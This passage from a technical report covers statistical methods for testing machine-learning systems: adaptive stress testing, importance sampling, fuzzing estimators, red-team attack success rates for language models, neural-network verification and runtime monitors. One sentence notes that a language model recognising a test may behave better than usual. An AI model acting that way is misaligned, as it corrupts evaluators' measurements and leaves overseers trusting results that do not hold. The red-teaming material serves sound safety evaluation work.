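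They do this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The program, called the agent, chooses the disturbances in a simulation of the system and its surroundings. In the standard version, the agent's rewards are:

- log p for each disturbance, where p is the disturbance's probability;
- −d if the run ends without a failure, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how far the system was from failing;
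- 0 if the run ends in a failure.

Like the severity score, the miss distance measures whether the agent is getting closer to a failure. The log p terms give likelier sequences a higher reward, since adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose three mild gusts, each with probability 0.1, cause a failure. Their rewards add up to log(0.001), or −6.9. If two ordinary gusts, each with probability 0.5, and one freak gust with probability 0.0001 also cause a failure, the total is −10.6, so the agent gets a higher reward for the three mild gusts.

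Lee and colleagues' agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method also common in programs that play Go. It builds a tree of possible sequences, extending the most promising branches more often and occasionally trying neglected ones. In many simulators, the agent can't set the disturbances directly, but it can choose the random number generator seeds that determine them. Engineers can replay any failure exactly by reusing its seeds.

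The most likely failure is generally not the largest error. A programme concerned about rare disasters could use this method and still miss them, because the agent is rewarded for finding more ordinary failures.

One of the first applications was to ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The agent looked for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes in simulated encounters involving two or three aircraft while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing the system, and reported the most likely failures to the developers.

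They also created a version that compares two systems, which they used on ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS. The agent runs both systems in parallel and looks for likely sequences in which the new one fails and the old one doesn't. Testers could use the same approach on retrained models to search directly for conditions in which the new version does worse than the old one.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, reports that researchers have since extended adaptive stress testing to flight management software, autonomous driving and large language models.

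### A comparison on flight management software

*Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, 2021) provides the clearest comparison with random testing. The system, which was still in development, was a trajectory predictor, the part of an airliner's flight management software that turns a list of waypoints into a flight path. A turn counted as a failure if its stated length differed by more than 10 feet from the length calculated from its angle and radius.

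Each of the four methods had 5,000 runs. Three of them set the waypoints and winds for simulated flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The fourth drew existing routes from a navigation database, which was the developers' existing way of looking for failures.

| Method | Failures in 5,000 runs | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Existing routes, drawn at random | 0 | None |
| Random waypoints and winds | 5 | Run 128 |
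| Cross-entropy method | 24 | Run 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | Run 61 |

The cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts its random sampling towards the worst cases found so far. Here it got stuck in one area and found extremely unlikely failures. By Moss's measure, the failures that adaptive stress testing found were about 13 times as likely as those that random testing found.

The count of 4,394 failures against 5 exaggerates the advantage of adaptive stress testing over random testing. Adaptive stress testing behaved much like random testing for about the first 500 runs, then concentrated on failures it had already found. It found its first failure within 61 runs, but this may have been partly luck, since random testing, with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, would have about a 6 per cent chance of doing the same. Moss acknowledges that some of the failures differ only slightly from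 each other. Many involved the same oddity, two identical waypoints in a row.

The number of distinct causes would be a fairer measure, but Moss doesn't report it. Still, some of the failures that only adaptive stress testing found involved waypoints that were close together but not identical. In one, two waypoints were about 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn continued for about three nautical miles beyond its intended end. Developers who had seen only the failures with identical waypoints might have fixed the software by deleting duplicates, which would have left this problem in place.

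Adaptive stress testing started slowly because the miss distance gave the agent little guidance. Among runs that didn't fail, adaptive stress testing and random testing produced similar distributions of miss distances. Moss concludes that the miss distance was a noisy measure of how close the software was to failing. The agent could exploit what it had learned only after it happened to find a failure.

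None of the existing routes caused a failure, so the developers' usual method could not have revealed the problem in 5,000 runs. But the problem may hardly matter if real flights follow similar routes. Moss notes that engineers would have to run each failure through the complete flight management system to judge its effect.

### Evidence on learned models

The undersea vehicle in Mullins's 2018 comparison did not rely on a learned model, and apparently neither did the flight software in Moss's 2021 comparison. The two comparisons show that a search can find failures in complex software much more efficiently than random testing, but they don't establish how often the performance of military ML models declines gradually enough to guide a search.

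Go provides the best evidence that searches can work on learned models. The adversary that discovered the ring attack trained first against weak early versions of KataGo, so it could improve gradually even though the full-strength program hardly ever lost. Military testers could try something similar by first searching for failures in an early or partly trained version of their model, then checking whether those failures carry over to the final one.

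Testers without a good simulator can search a library of real images. Moss proposes a method for this and applies it to a neural network that reads handwritten digits. The method compresses each image to a few numbers, trains a second model to predict which images the network will get wrong, and tests those first. As it finds more failures, its predictions should improve. This saves effort when running the system is expensive, but it can find only failures caused by images already in the library.

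### How a search can go wrong

The flight software test shows how easily a search can use most of its tests on one failure. This usually happens because the search rule rewards severity and gives too little weight to novelty. Testers can raise κ, penalise cases close to known failures, or restart the search from several places. They can also group similar failures before counting them. Lee and colleagues mention an algorithm that sorts failures into categories automatically, and RAPT groups its results in a similar way.

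A search may also stop at a moderately bad case and miss a much worse one. Moss tested this on an artificial surface with many shallow dips and one deepest point. With 100 runs and a starting area far from the deepest point, the ordinary cross-entropy method reached 15 per cent of the full depth on average. A version that used a surrogate model reached 71 per cent. Neither found the deepest point, and a team testing a real system wouldn't know how much worse the worst case was than the one it had found.

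A poor severity score can be even more damaging. The model's own confidence is a bad choice for the score, as it is in planned experiments. KataGo often predicted an almost certain win until just before it lost the ring, so its confidence would have given almost no warning of the failure to guide a search. It is safer to base the score on facts that testers control, such as the true position of a simulated vehicle.

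A search can also miss failures that its score doesn't measure. If the drone's team scored only missed vehicles, the search would not be directed toward civilian buses that the model labels as military vehicles. Running a separate search for each type of error would take more tests but avoid this problem.

Finally, an automated search is limited to the conditions its designers included. The drone's six factors don't include snow, so no number of runs would reveal a failure in snow. Adaptive stress testing has the same limitation, because the agent can choose only from disturbances that the simulator can produce. Which failures count as likely also depends on the probabilities someone assigned to those disturbances. In Moss's experiment, these came partly from an expert, who set the typical distance and direction between waypoints, and partly from weather data, which supplied the wind figures.

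### What human red teams add

People can think of conditions that nobody put in the simulator. For example, Marines approached DARPA's detector under a cardboard box, a condition that an automated search over range and haze would not have generated.

A human red team can also look for causes of failure outside the model's inputs. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, by Smith, Martinez and colleagues, describes a red-teaming process developed at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. The team includes specialists in machine learning and in attacks on it, and consults experts in the mission. Where it has access, it inspects the training data, compares them with data from where the system will operate, and reviews the source code. It also independently retrains and re-evaluates the model.

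These checks can reveal problems that a search over weather and viewing angles would miss, such as mislabelled images or a wrong threshold in a configuration file. They can also make a search more efficient. If the team notices that the training data contain few partly hidden vehicles in haze, it can test those conditions first instead of spreading its first 100 cases evenly across all conditions.

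Smith and colleagues' process is sequential too. The team tries out the weaknesses it has found, then assesses how much each would affect the mission, and it can return to any earlier step if it discovers a gap. The paper presents the process as an initial set of considerations and does not compare it with automated search, so it provides no evidence on how many more failures such a team would find.

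Human red-teamers can try far fewer cases than software can, and another team might try entirely different ones. They may also stop once they find a striking example. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that red-teaming becomes an exercise for show if nobody tracks the problems it finds, ranks them by risk, fixes them and checks that the fixes haven't caused new ones.

The two approaches work well together. Once a Marine has thought of the cardboard box, engineers can add boxes to the simulator as a new factor, and the automated search can vary their size, colour and speed to find how far the weakness extends.

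## What can be concluded when a search finds failures, or finds none?

When a search finds a failure, testers know that the system can fail in those conditions. They need to do more work to estimate how often it will fail in service, because they searched conditions in which failure seemed likely. The red-teaming process that Smith and colleagues describe ends with a report on each risk, its effect on the mission and possible remedies, which is a sensible form for such results.

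### Why search results are not failure rates

Suppose the drone's team runs 100 trials in conditions drawn at random from the operational profile and sees 2 failures. The team then uses a search to run 400 more trials and finds 60 failures. Only the random trials represent real missions, so the unbiased estimate of the failure rate is 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.2 to 7 per cent. Pooling all 500 trials would give a biased estimate of 62/500, or 12.4 per cent.

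The pooled figure also depends on how long the search runs. If the search runs another 400 trials close to the failures it has already found, and 200 of those trials fail, the pooled figure rises to 29 per cent even though the drone has not changed.

Testers could correct for the search if they knew how likely it was to choose each case, but most searches don't allow this. A rule that always runs the highest-scoring case gives that case a probability of 1 and every other case a probability of 0, so the results contain no information about the cases it didn't run. Testers should report the random and searched trials separately.

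Random trials can also mislead if the team uses the results to decide when to stop testing. Suppose the drone fails in 2 per cent of trials, and the team stops at the first failure and reports one divided by the number of trials as the failure rate. The reported rate will average 8 per cent, because an occasional failure in the first few trials produces a very high estimate. Fixing the number of trials in advance removes this bias.

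### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets testers concentrate on dangerous conditions and still estimate a failure probability. They draw conditions from a distribution of their own choosing, then weight the results to undo the distortion. Let f(x) be the probability density of condition x under the operational profile and q(x) its density under the testers' distribution. Let I(x) be 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate from n trials is

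(1/n) × [I(x₁) × f(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + I(xₙ) × f(xₙ)/q(xₙ)].

A failure in a condition that testers sample ten times as often as it occurs in service counts for a tenth as much.

The drone's 500-metre position errors occur throughout a failure region that has a probability of 0.000729 under the operational profile. Suppose the drone makes no other large errors. The team runs 20 per cent of its trials in that region, drawing conditions there in proportion to the operational profile, and the rest elsewhere. Each failure then has a weight of 0.000729/0.2 = 0.003645. In 1,000 trials the team sees about 200 failures, so its estimate of the failure probability is about 200 × 0.003645/1,000 = 0.000729, which is correct.

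The relative standard error, the typical error as a share of the true value, is √(0.8/200), or about 6 per cent. With 1,000 plain random trials it would be about 117 per cent, and the team would usually see one failure or none. The team would need about 343,000 random trials to match the precision of importance sampling.

That comparison is favourable, since a team that knew the region so exactly could calculate its probability without any trials. If the team instead knows only that the failure occurs somewhere in a wider zone around the region, it might run half its trials in that zone. Only one in 64 conditions in the zone causes the failure, so 1,000 trials produce about eight failures and the relative standard error is 36 per cent. Matching this precision with random trials would take about 11,000 of them, so the reduction in trials is much smaller but still useful.

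An undiscovered failure region is a more serious problem. Suppose there is a second region as large as the first, and the team splits its trials 20 to 80 as before. There is a 56 per cent chance that none of the 1,000 trials lands in the second region. If none does, the estimate will be half the true failure rate, but the calculated standard error will still be about 6 per cent because it reflects only the failures the team saw.

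The formula is still right on average over many repeats. When a trial lands in the second region, its weight is about 1.25, and that one failure raises the estimate from 0.0007 to 0.002. But a team that runs the test once is more likely than not to get an estimate that is too low and looks precise. If the team puts every trial in the first region, it can't discover the second.

### How much has importance sampling saved in practice?

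In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested self-driving software on a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of highway with five other cars. They varied the cars' starting positions and speeds, along with about 400 numbers, learned from recordings of real traffic, that controlled how the other drivers behaved. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. They used the cross-entropy method to learn where to sample, and the search converged on conditions in which other cars boxed in the test car and the cars behind drove 20 per cent faster.

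The learned distribution produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain random sampling. The saving in effort is less clear. For a danger that arose about once in 80,000 runs of one version of the software, the standard error from 100,000 runs was 8.9 per million with importance sampling and 14.1 per million without it. But learning the distribution had taken another 500,000 runs. Plain sampling with all 600,000 would have had a standard error of about 4.5 per million, so in this case it would have given a more precise estimate than importance sampling.

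Importance sampling did better on a second version, which steered using camera images. Learning took only 20,000 runs. Another 50,000 runs gave a standard error of 18 per million for the rarest danger, compared with 46 per million for 50,000 plain runs.

The first version's results may also include an estimate that is too low. For a more common danger, importance sampling gave a probability of 0.108 per cent, while 1.3 million random runs gave 0.133 per cent, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. This could be chance, since the researchers compared four thresholds, but the same gap could also appear if the learned distribution gave too little probability to some kinds of danger.

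O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated probability is only as good as the model of ordinary traffic behind it. They could build that model from public recordings, but a team modelling an enemy's behaviour usually won't have comparable data. They also left it to future work to find methods that cope better with large numbers of factors. A later paper, *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), uses deep learning to address that problem.

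The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* samples answers from an altered copy of a language model that is more willing to give harmful ones, then weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the sampling model. Researchers can calculate these probabilities exactly, so the weights for a given request don't depend on a guess. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than brute-force sampling to produce matching estimates. The sampling model must be able to produce every answer that the original can, so the researchers blend the altered copy with the original. Each estimate applies to only one wording of a request, and even innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

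### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. Suppose the drone's outlines of vehicles get worse throughout the wider zone before detection fails completely. The team first estimates the chance that a random mission falls in the zone, which is 4.7 per cent. It then slightly varies the missions that fell in the zone to generate more cases there, and estimates the chance that one of these is in the failure region, which is 1.6 per cent. Multiplying the two gives 0.073 per cent.

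With 500 trials in each step, the relative standard error is about 41 per cent, compared with 117 per cent for 1,000 random trials. In practice it would be somewhat larger, because slightly varied copies of the same cases aren't independent. Like a search that follows a slope, the method needs performance to decline gradually. Otherwise, it is no better than random sampling.

Engineers have long used such methods on conventional designs. Crespo, Stanford and Alexandrov (2025), in *A Data-driven Approach to Risk-aware Robust Design*, list importance sampling and subset simulation, a form of splitting, among the ways to reduce the computation needed to estimate small failure probabilities. They also warn that designs based on a poor model of the uncertain conditions may perform far worse in practice than expected.

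### When a search finds nothing

When a search finds no failures, the system may still have some. How much the result should reassure testers depends on how likely the search was to find a failure region if one existed.

If the drone has a failure region, the 112-trial search of its simulator has about a 99 per cent chance of finding it when performance declines gradually around the region, and about an 8 per cent chance when performance drops suddenly. Suppose the team initially thinks there is an even chance that the drone has such a region. After a search that finds no failures, that chance falls to about 1 per cent if the decline would be gradual, but only to 48 per cent if it would be sudden. The number of trials is the same in both cases, so a reader learns very little from it.

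Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts this in general terms. Let q₁ be the chance that a search succeeds against a system with unacceptable risk, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After an empty search,

new odds of unacceptable risk = old odds × (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

If q₁ is 90 per cent and q₀ is 10 per cent, a search that finds nothing cuts the odds that the system is unacceptable to a ninth. If q₀ is 85 per cent, the odds fall by only a third, because the search nearly always finds something whether or not the system is acceptable. A red team's record of successful attacks is therefore not enough to show how much can be concluded when it finds nothing. These percentages are illustrations, not measurements of real red teams.

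Kaur also points out that a red-teamer who makes 100 attempts, each building on the last, has run one trial rather than 100. The rule of three therefore does not apply to those attempts, and they do not show that the failure rate is below 3 per cent. A second trial requires someone else to start from scratch, without knowing what the first person tried.

Testers can measure q₁ by planting faults. The drone's team could train 20 copies of the model with deliberate failure regions, for example by mislabelling training images that combine haze with heavy clutter. The team would mix these with ordinary copies and give them all to a red team that doesn't know which is which. If the red team finds 16 of the 20 planted faults, its detection rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 56 to 94 per cent.

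The result applies only to faults like the planted ones. A red team may be good at finding large regions with gradual edges but very bad at finding small ones with sharp edges, so testers should plant both kinds and report the results separately. A language model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual, in which case the detection rate measured on the planted copies will be too high. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build reference models with known capabilities but hardly ever report how often their red teams succeed against them.

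Testers may also have reasons not to find flaws. Smith and colleagues want the assessment team to be independent of the developers and the mission team, so that nobody has to risk a career or a working relationship to report a flaw.

### Estimating what remains undiscovered

Software testers face the same question when they use fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) answers it with a method from ecology, treating each path through the program's code as a species and each input as an animal caught in a survey. If many paths have been reached only once, there are probably more that haven't been reached at all.

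The Good–Turing estimator makes this precise. Alan Turing and I.J. Good invented it in connection with their wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. If f₁ species have appeared exactly once in n inputs, then

chance that the next input is a new species ≈ f₁/n.

To see why, suppose we remove one input at random from the sample. Its species is missing from the remaining inputs only if that species appeared once, which is true for f₁ of the n inputs.

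Böhme fuzzed a widely used image-processing library for a week without finding a crash. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was about 0.8 in a million. An input that crashed the program would count as taking a new path, so these figures are also upper limits on the estimated chance that the next input would cause a crash. A tester can decide in advance what risk is acceptable and stop when the estimate falls below it.

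A related formula estimates the number of undiscovered species as about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. After 24 hours, 42 paths had appeared twice, and the formula gave an estimate of about 107 still undiscovered. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found roughly 300 more. This is consistent with the formula, which is designed to give a lower limit, but a tester who treated the estimate as a forecast would have stopped too soon.

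These estimates assume that the chance of encountering each species stays the same throughout the test. Böhme's fuzzer broke that assumption because it kept inputs that reached new code and generated more like them. Estimates in the first few hours were often far off. One run seemed to level off at about 2,000 paths, then jumped to about 2,500 after some 65 hours. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk when fuzzing is adaptive. It also found that an engineer who relies on them may need to test orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. The paper proposes new estimators that account for the adaptation.

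The Good–Turing estimate can also be too high. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) treat individual pieces of code, rather than whole paths, as species. One unusual input may then reach a thousand new pieces. In their example, this raises the estimate to 10.2 after 100 inputs, which cannot be a probability because it is above 1. They instead use the share of inputs that reach at least one piece of code seen only once, which gives 3 per cent. In tests on eight real programs, using the usual method to decide when to stop wasted about seven times as much testing time as using theirs.

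Applying this to a learned model is harder, because a typical neural network performs the same calculations on every image, so the path through its code gives testers almost no information. They could sort failures by apparent cause instead. Suppose the drone misses 19 vehicles in 320 random trials, and the team identifies five causes that account for 8, 6, 3, 1 and 1 of the misses. Two causes appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next trial reveals a new cause is 2/320, or 0.6 per cent. If no cause had appeared exactly once, the estimate would have been zero, although a failure region containing 0.07 per cent of conditions could easily remain. The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides the causes.

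### Forecasts from near misses

Jones and colleagues point out that a search for rare behaviour can find cases too unusual to occur in use and miss others because it looks in the wrong place. For language models, they instead forecast such behaviour by extrapolating from the riskiest requests in a random sample.

They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across a whole deployment, which can be high even if no single request is likely to produce one. If each of 10,000 requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or 63 per cent. Their forecasts for deployments of up to 500,000 requests, based on samples of 1,000, were typically wrong by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for forecasts made by fitting a bell curve to all the requests. An error of 20 times is too large for checking whether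 a system meets a numerical requirement, but testers may still be able to use the forecasts to decide which of several risks deserves more testing.

The forecasts helped somewhat in planning searches. With a fixed amount of computing, the researchers had to choose between many attacks from a model that needed little compute and fewer from one that needed more. Their forecasts were right about which option was better 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always choosing the option that was more often successful. When the two options differed more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79 per cent of the time.

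The drone's team could try a similar forecast using the share of each vehicle that the model's outline misses, if that share grows as the model gets closer to missing the vehicle entirely. As with language models, the forecast would not cover an enemy who adapts.

### When red-team scores can be compared

Red teams often report an attack success rate, and buyers want to use it to compare systems. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this makes sense only if the rates estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and the measurements are valid.

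Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study which reported that a new attack on a language model succeeded 89 per cent of the time and an older one 31 per cent. But the new attack had 392 attempts at each request, from which a scoring program picked the most promising answer, while the old attack was judged on a single answer. A request that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated each of 160 plain requests 50 times, with the model set to give very varied answers, they got at least one harmful answer to 83 per cent of the requests. Another study had reported 88 per cent for the best of 17 designed attacks on the same model, although it used a different judge.

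The number of attempts can also change how two systems compare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, the models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of 313 requests when the researchers took one answer per request. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests and Qwen to 64 per cent.

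A measured attack success rate may not be valid if whoever judges the answers makes mistakes. Suppose attacks on two systems really succeed half the time, and a judge classifies 80 per cent of each system's answers correctly. For the first system, the judge recognises 90 per cent of successful attacks but also counts 30 per cent of failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60 per cent. For the second, the judge recognises 76 per cent of successful attacks and counts 16 per cent of failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 46 per cent. The second system looks safer, although the only difference is in the judge's mistakes.

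*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 red-teaming papers and compares eight ways of judging the same answers. The choice of judge and cutoff could change the attack success rate and, in one comparison, which of two models seemed more robust. The experiments covered only two models and two attacks, so they show that this can happen but not how often. This is less of a problem for the drone's team, which knows where it placed each simulated vehicle, than for a team testing a language model's advice to commanders, which has no set of correct answers to compare against.

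If the drone's developers retrain the model, replaying the old attacks will make the new version look more robust than it is, as happened when KataGo's developer trained it against a known attack. A fair comparison needs new searches of both versions, with the same time, information, simulator and definition of failure, and several independent campaigns against each. Even then, there may be too few campaigns to tell the versions apart. If five of six campaigns succeed against the old version and two of six against the new one, a difference at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time even if both versions were equally vulnerable.

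## Can worst-case behaviour be bounded by proof or by a runtime monitor?

A search that finds no failures doesn't show that there are none. Formal verification can show this within limits, by proving mathematically that no input in a stated region makes the network produce a forbidden output. Runtime assurance allows for bad outputs by adding a monitor that switches to a more dependable fallback before they do harm.

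### How a verifier works

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, give the example of an unmanned aircraft whose network receives the distance x to an intruder and the angle y from which it approaches, and returns a steering angle. They want to prove that the steering angle never exceeds 20 when x is between 4 and 6 and y is between 1 and 5. The network has two hidden neurons,

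a = 2x + 3y and b = x + y,

and its output is a − b. Both neurons are always positive in this region, so ReLU changes nothing.

Interval arithmetic carries the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity through the layers. Here a lies between 2×4 + 3×1 = 11 and 2×6 + 3×5 = 27, and b lies between 5 and 11. The output must therefore lie between 11 − 11 = 0 and 27 − 5 = 22. Since 22 is above the limit, this calculation does not prove that the output stays within the limit.

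The network can't actually output 22. For a to be 27, x must be 6 and y must be 5, but for b to be 5, x must be 4 and y must be 1. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both neurons depend on the same inputs. Splitting the region reduces this error:

| Range of y | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 11 to 21 | 5 to 9 | 2 to 16 |
| 3 to 5 | 17 to 27 | 7 to 11 | 6 to 20 |

Neither half can exceed 20, which proves the property for every one of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

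A better method keeps the formulas instead of only their limits. Since a − b = x + 2y, this method gives the exact output range, 6 to 16. In larger networks, some neurons have inputs that could be either negative or positive, so no single linear formula describes their output. Verifiers enclose such a neuron's output between straight lines. If its input can range from −2 to 6, the upper line allows an output of 1.5 at an input of 0, where the true output is 0. These errors build up from layer to layer.

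A verifier can remove the error at one neuron by treating negative and positive inputs as separate cases, but each split can double the number of cases. Splitting 300 neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 10⁹⁰, so good tools first split the neurons that most affect the output.

When the bounds are still too loose, the tool can look for an input that breaks the property under the loosened description and run it through the real network. If the input breaks the property there too, testers have a counterexample they can replay. If it doesn't, the tool splits again. The process ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout, and a timeout doesn't show whether the property holds.

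### What verifiers can handle

The Department of Defense cites Neurify, a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, to show what is feasible. Its developers' paper, *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018), reports that Neurify was on average 5,000 times faster than an earlier tool, Reluplex.

That example is now out of date. Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 per cent of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which two researchers built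 in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 92 per cent.

The table gives the winner's results on some of the problem sets.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten rules about turn advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photo classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Same label after limited changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
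| Indoor object classifiers (MetaRoom) | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | Same label if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, but their operations are more complicated, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer problem set, had removed the easy problems from it.

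ACAS Xu shows how much verification tools have improved. Its 45 networks advise unmanned aircraft which way to turn. When researchers first tried to verify them, some problems took days and others never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems, each within a limit of about two minutes. But each network has only five inputs, and most of the rules checked concern a single piece of advice. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advice and on how the aircraft respond, so ruling out a collision requires a separate proof.

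Verifiers can also bound the probability of failure instead of the worst case. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates lower and upper limits on the chance that ACAS Xu gives unsafe advice under a stated distribution of inputs.

Verifiers are software and can be wrong. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the competition's winner. That set contains few if any problems with known counterexamples, so it could hardly expose a false proof. The organisers penalised ACT for ten answers on other sets, and penalised the winner once. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that other programs can check.

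Rounding creates another gap. The Department of Defense warns that most formal methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, often coarsely when running learned models. A property that holds by a very thin margin in the proof may therefore fail on the aircraft's computer.

### Stating the property

Verification needs a mathematical statement of what must not happen, such as the label changing when no pixel changes by more than 1/255. The requirement that a model recognise a tank in fog can't be stated this way, because nobody can specify which combinations of pixel values show one, and such a specification would already be most of a tank detector.

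The properties that researchers can state for images tend to cover very small regions. In the MetaRoom problems, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Proving such a property may rule out brittleness at one spot, but it provides almost no evidence about how a drone will perform when it sees the same vehicle from ten metres further away.

Enlarging the region lowers accuracy. Researchers often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and provably still labels correctly after any change up to a set size. Ladner and colleagues tested classifiers of small photographs that had been trained to be easy to verify. One network had an ordinary accuracy of 84 per cent and a certified accuracy of 66 per cent for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were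 57 and 35 per cent.

Certified accuracy is also an average, taken over the test images, of a worst-case result around each one. If the drone's team proved that all 320 of its test images were safe from small changes, the failure region could still lie between the 320 small regions covered by the proofs.

A team can come closer to proving how a network behaves in fog by attaching a second network that generates images from a few numbers, then verifying the two together. In one set of competition problems, a generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a given distance, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. The winner solved 20 of these 21 problems and found counterexamples in 12. The drone's team could do the same with haze as one of the numbers. But the proof would cover only images the generator can draw, so it would give little assurance about real fog that looks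 different.

Testers can check every case if a table already holds the right answers. The designers of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, calculated the best advice for each situation in a large grid. The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can compress the table but gets some entries wrong.

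In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) ran every grid point through such networks for two simplified versions of the system. They stored the entries that the network got wrong in a small lookup table, which overrides the network. Their best networks were right on at least 97 per cent of entries, and with the lookup table they were right on all of them. Together, the network and lookup table were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table in one version and more than ten times smaller in the other.

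This guarantee holds only at the grid points. An earlier study used verifiers to check continuous boxes between grid values, which gives a stronger guarantee but is harder to do. Both approaches need a trusted table of correct answers, and no such table exists for recognising tanks in fog.

A proof also applies only to the exact network that the tool examined. If developers retrain the network, they have to verify it again.

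### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance doesn't require a proof about the learned model. In the design that the Department of Defense describes, the model runs alongside a less capable but more dependable alternative. A decision module decides in real time which output to use. It might switch to the alternative in any of these cases:

- the system is in a state that was rare or absent in training;
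- the input lies outside the range of the training data;
- the output lies outside the range seen during training;
- a very small change in the input would change the output.

With a runtime monitor, the model makes as many errors as before, but fewer of them affect the mission. Monitoring works best when instruments can measure the danger directly. For example, the F-16 fighter has an automatic system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls its wings level and pulls up. It can do this without determining why the pilot, or a program flying the aircraft, made the mistake.

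Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a less abrupt system, which they tested in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that AI software can also fly. The system repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. Let h be the smallest margin by which the aircraft would stay within its limits during that turn. The system sends the aircraft the command

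(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

and β controls how early the system steps in. If β is 1, a margin of 3 gives λ = 0.05, so the pilot has almost full control. A margin of 0.5 gives λ = 0.61, and at zero margin the backup takes over completely.

Singletary and colleagues prove that an aircraft that starts within the safe set of states stays there whatever the pilot commands. The proof would also hold for an arbitrarily bad AI pilot, so it gives a worst-case bound for a system that contains an unverified part. However, it relies on a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind.

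In 14 flight tests, a human pilot rather than an AI deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The team counted all 14 as successes, although the g-force slightly overshot its limit because the controls respond with a delay.

A runtime monitor can use an altimeter to check how close an aircraft is to its minimum altitude, but no instrument directly detects that a drone has mistaken a bus for a tank. Monitors for recognition tasks therefore have to rely on indirect signs of error, such as unfamiliar inputs.

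### What testers then have to check

The Department of Defense warns that runtime assurance can make testing considerably more complicated, and lists what testers must verify.

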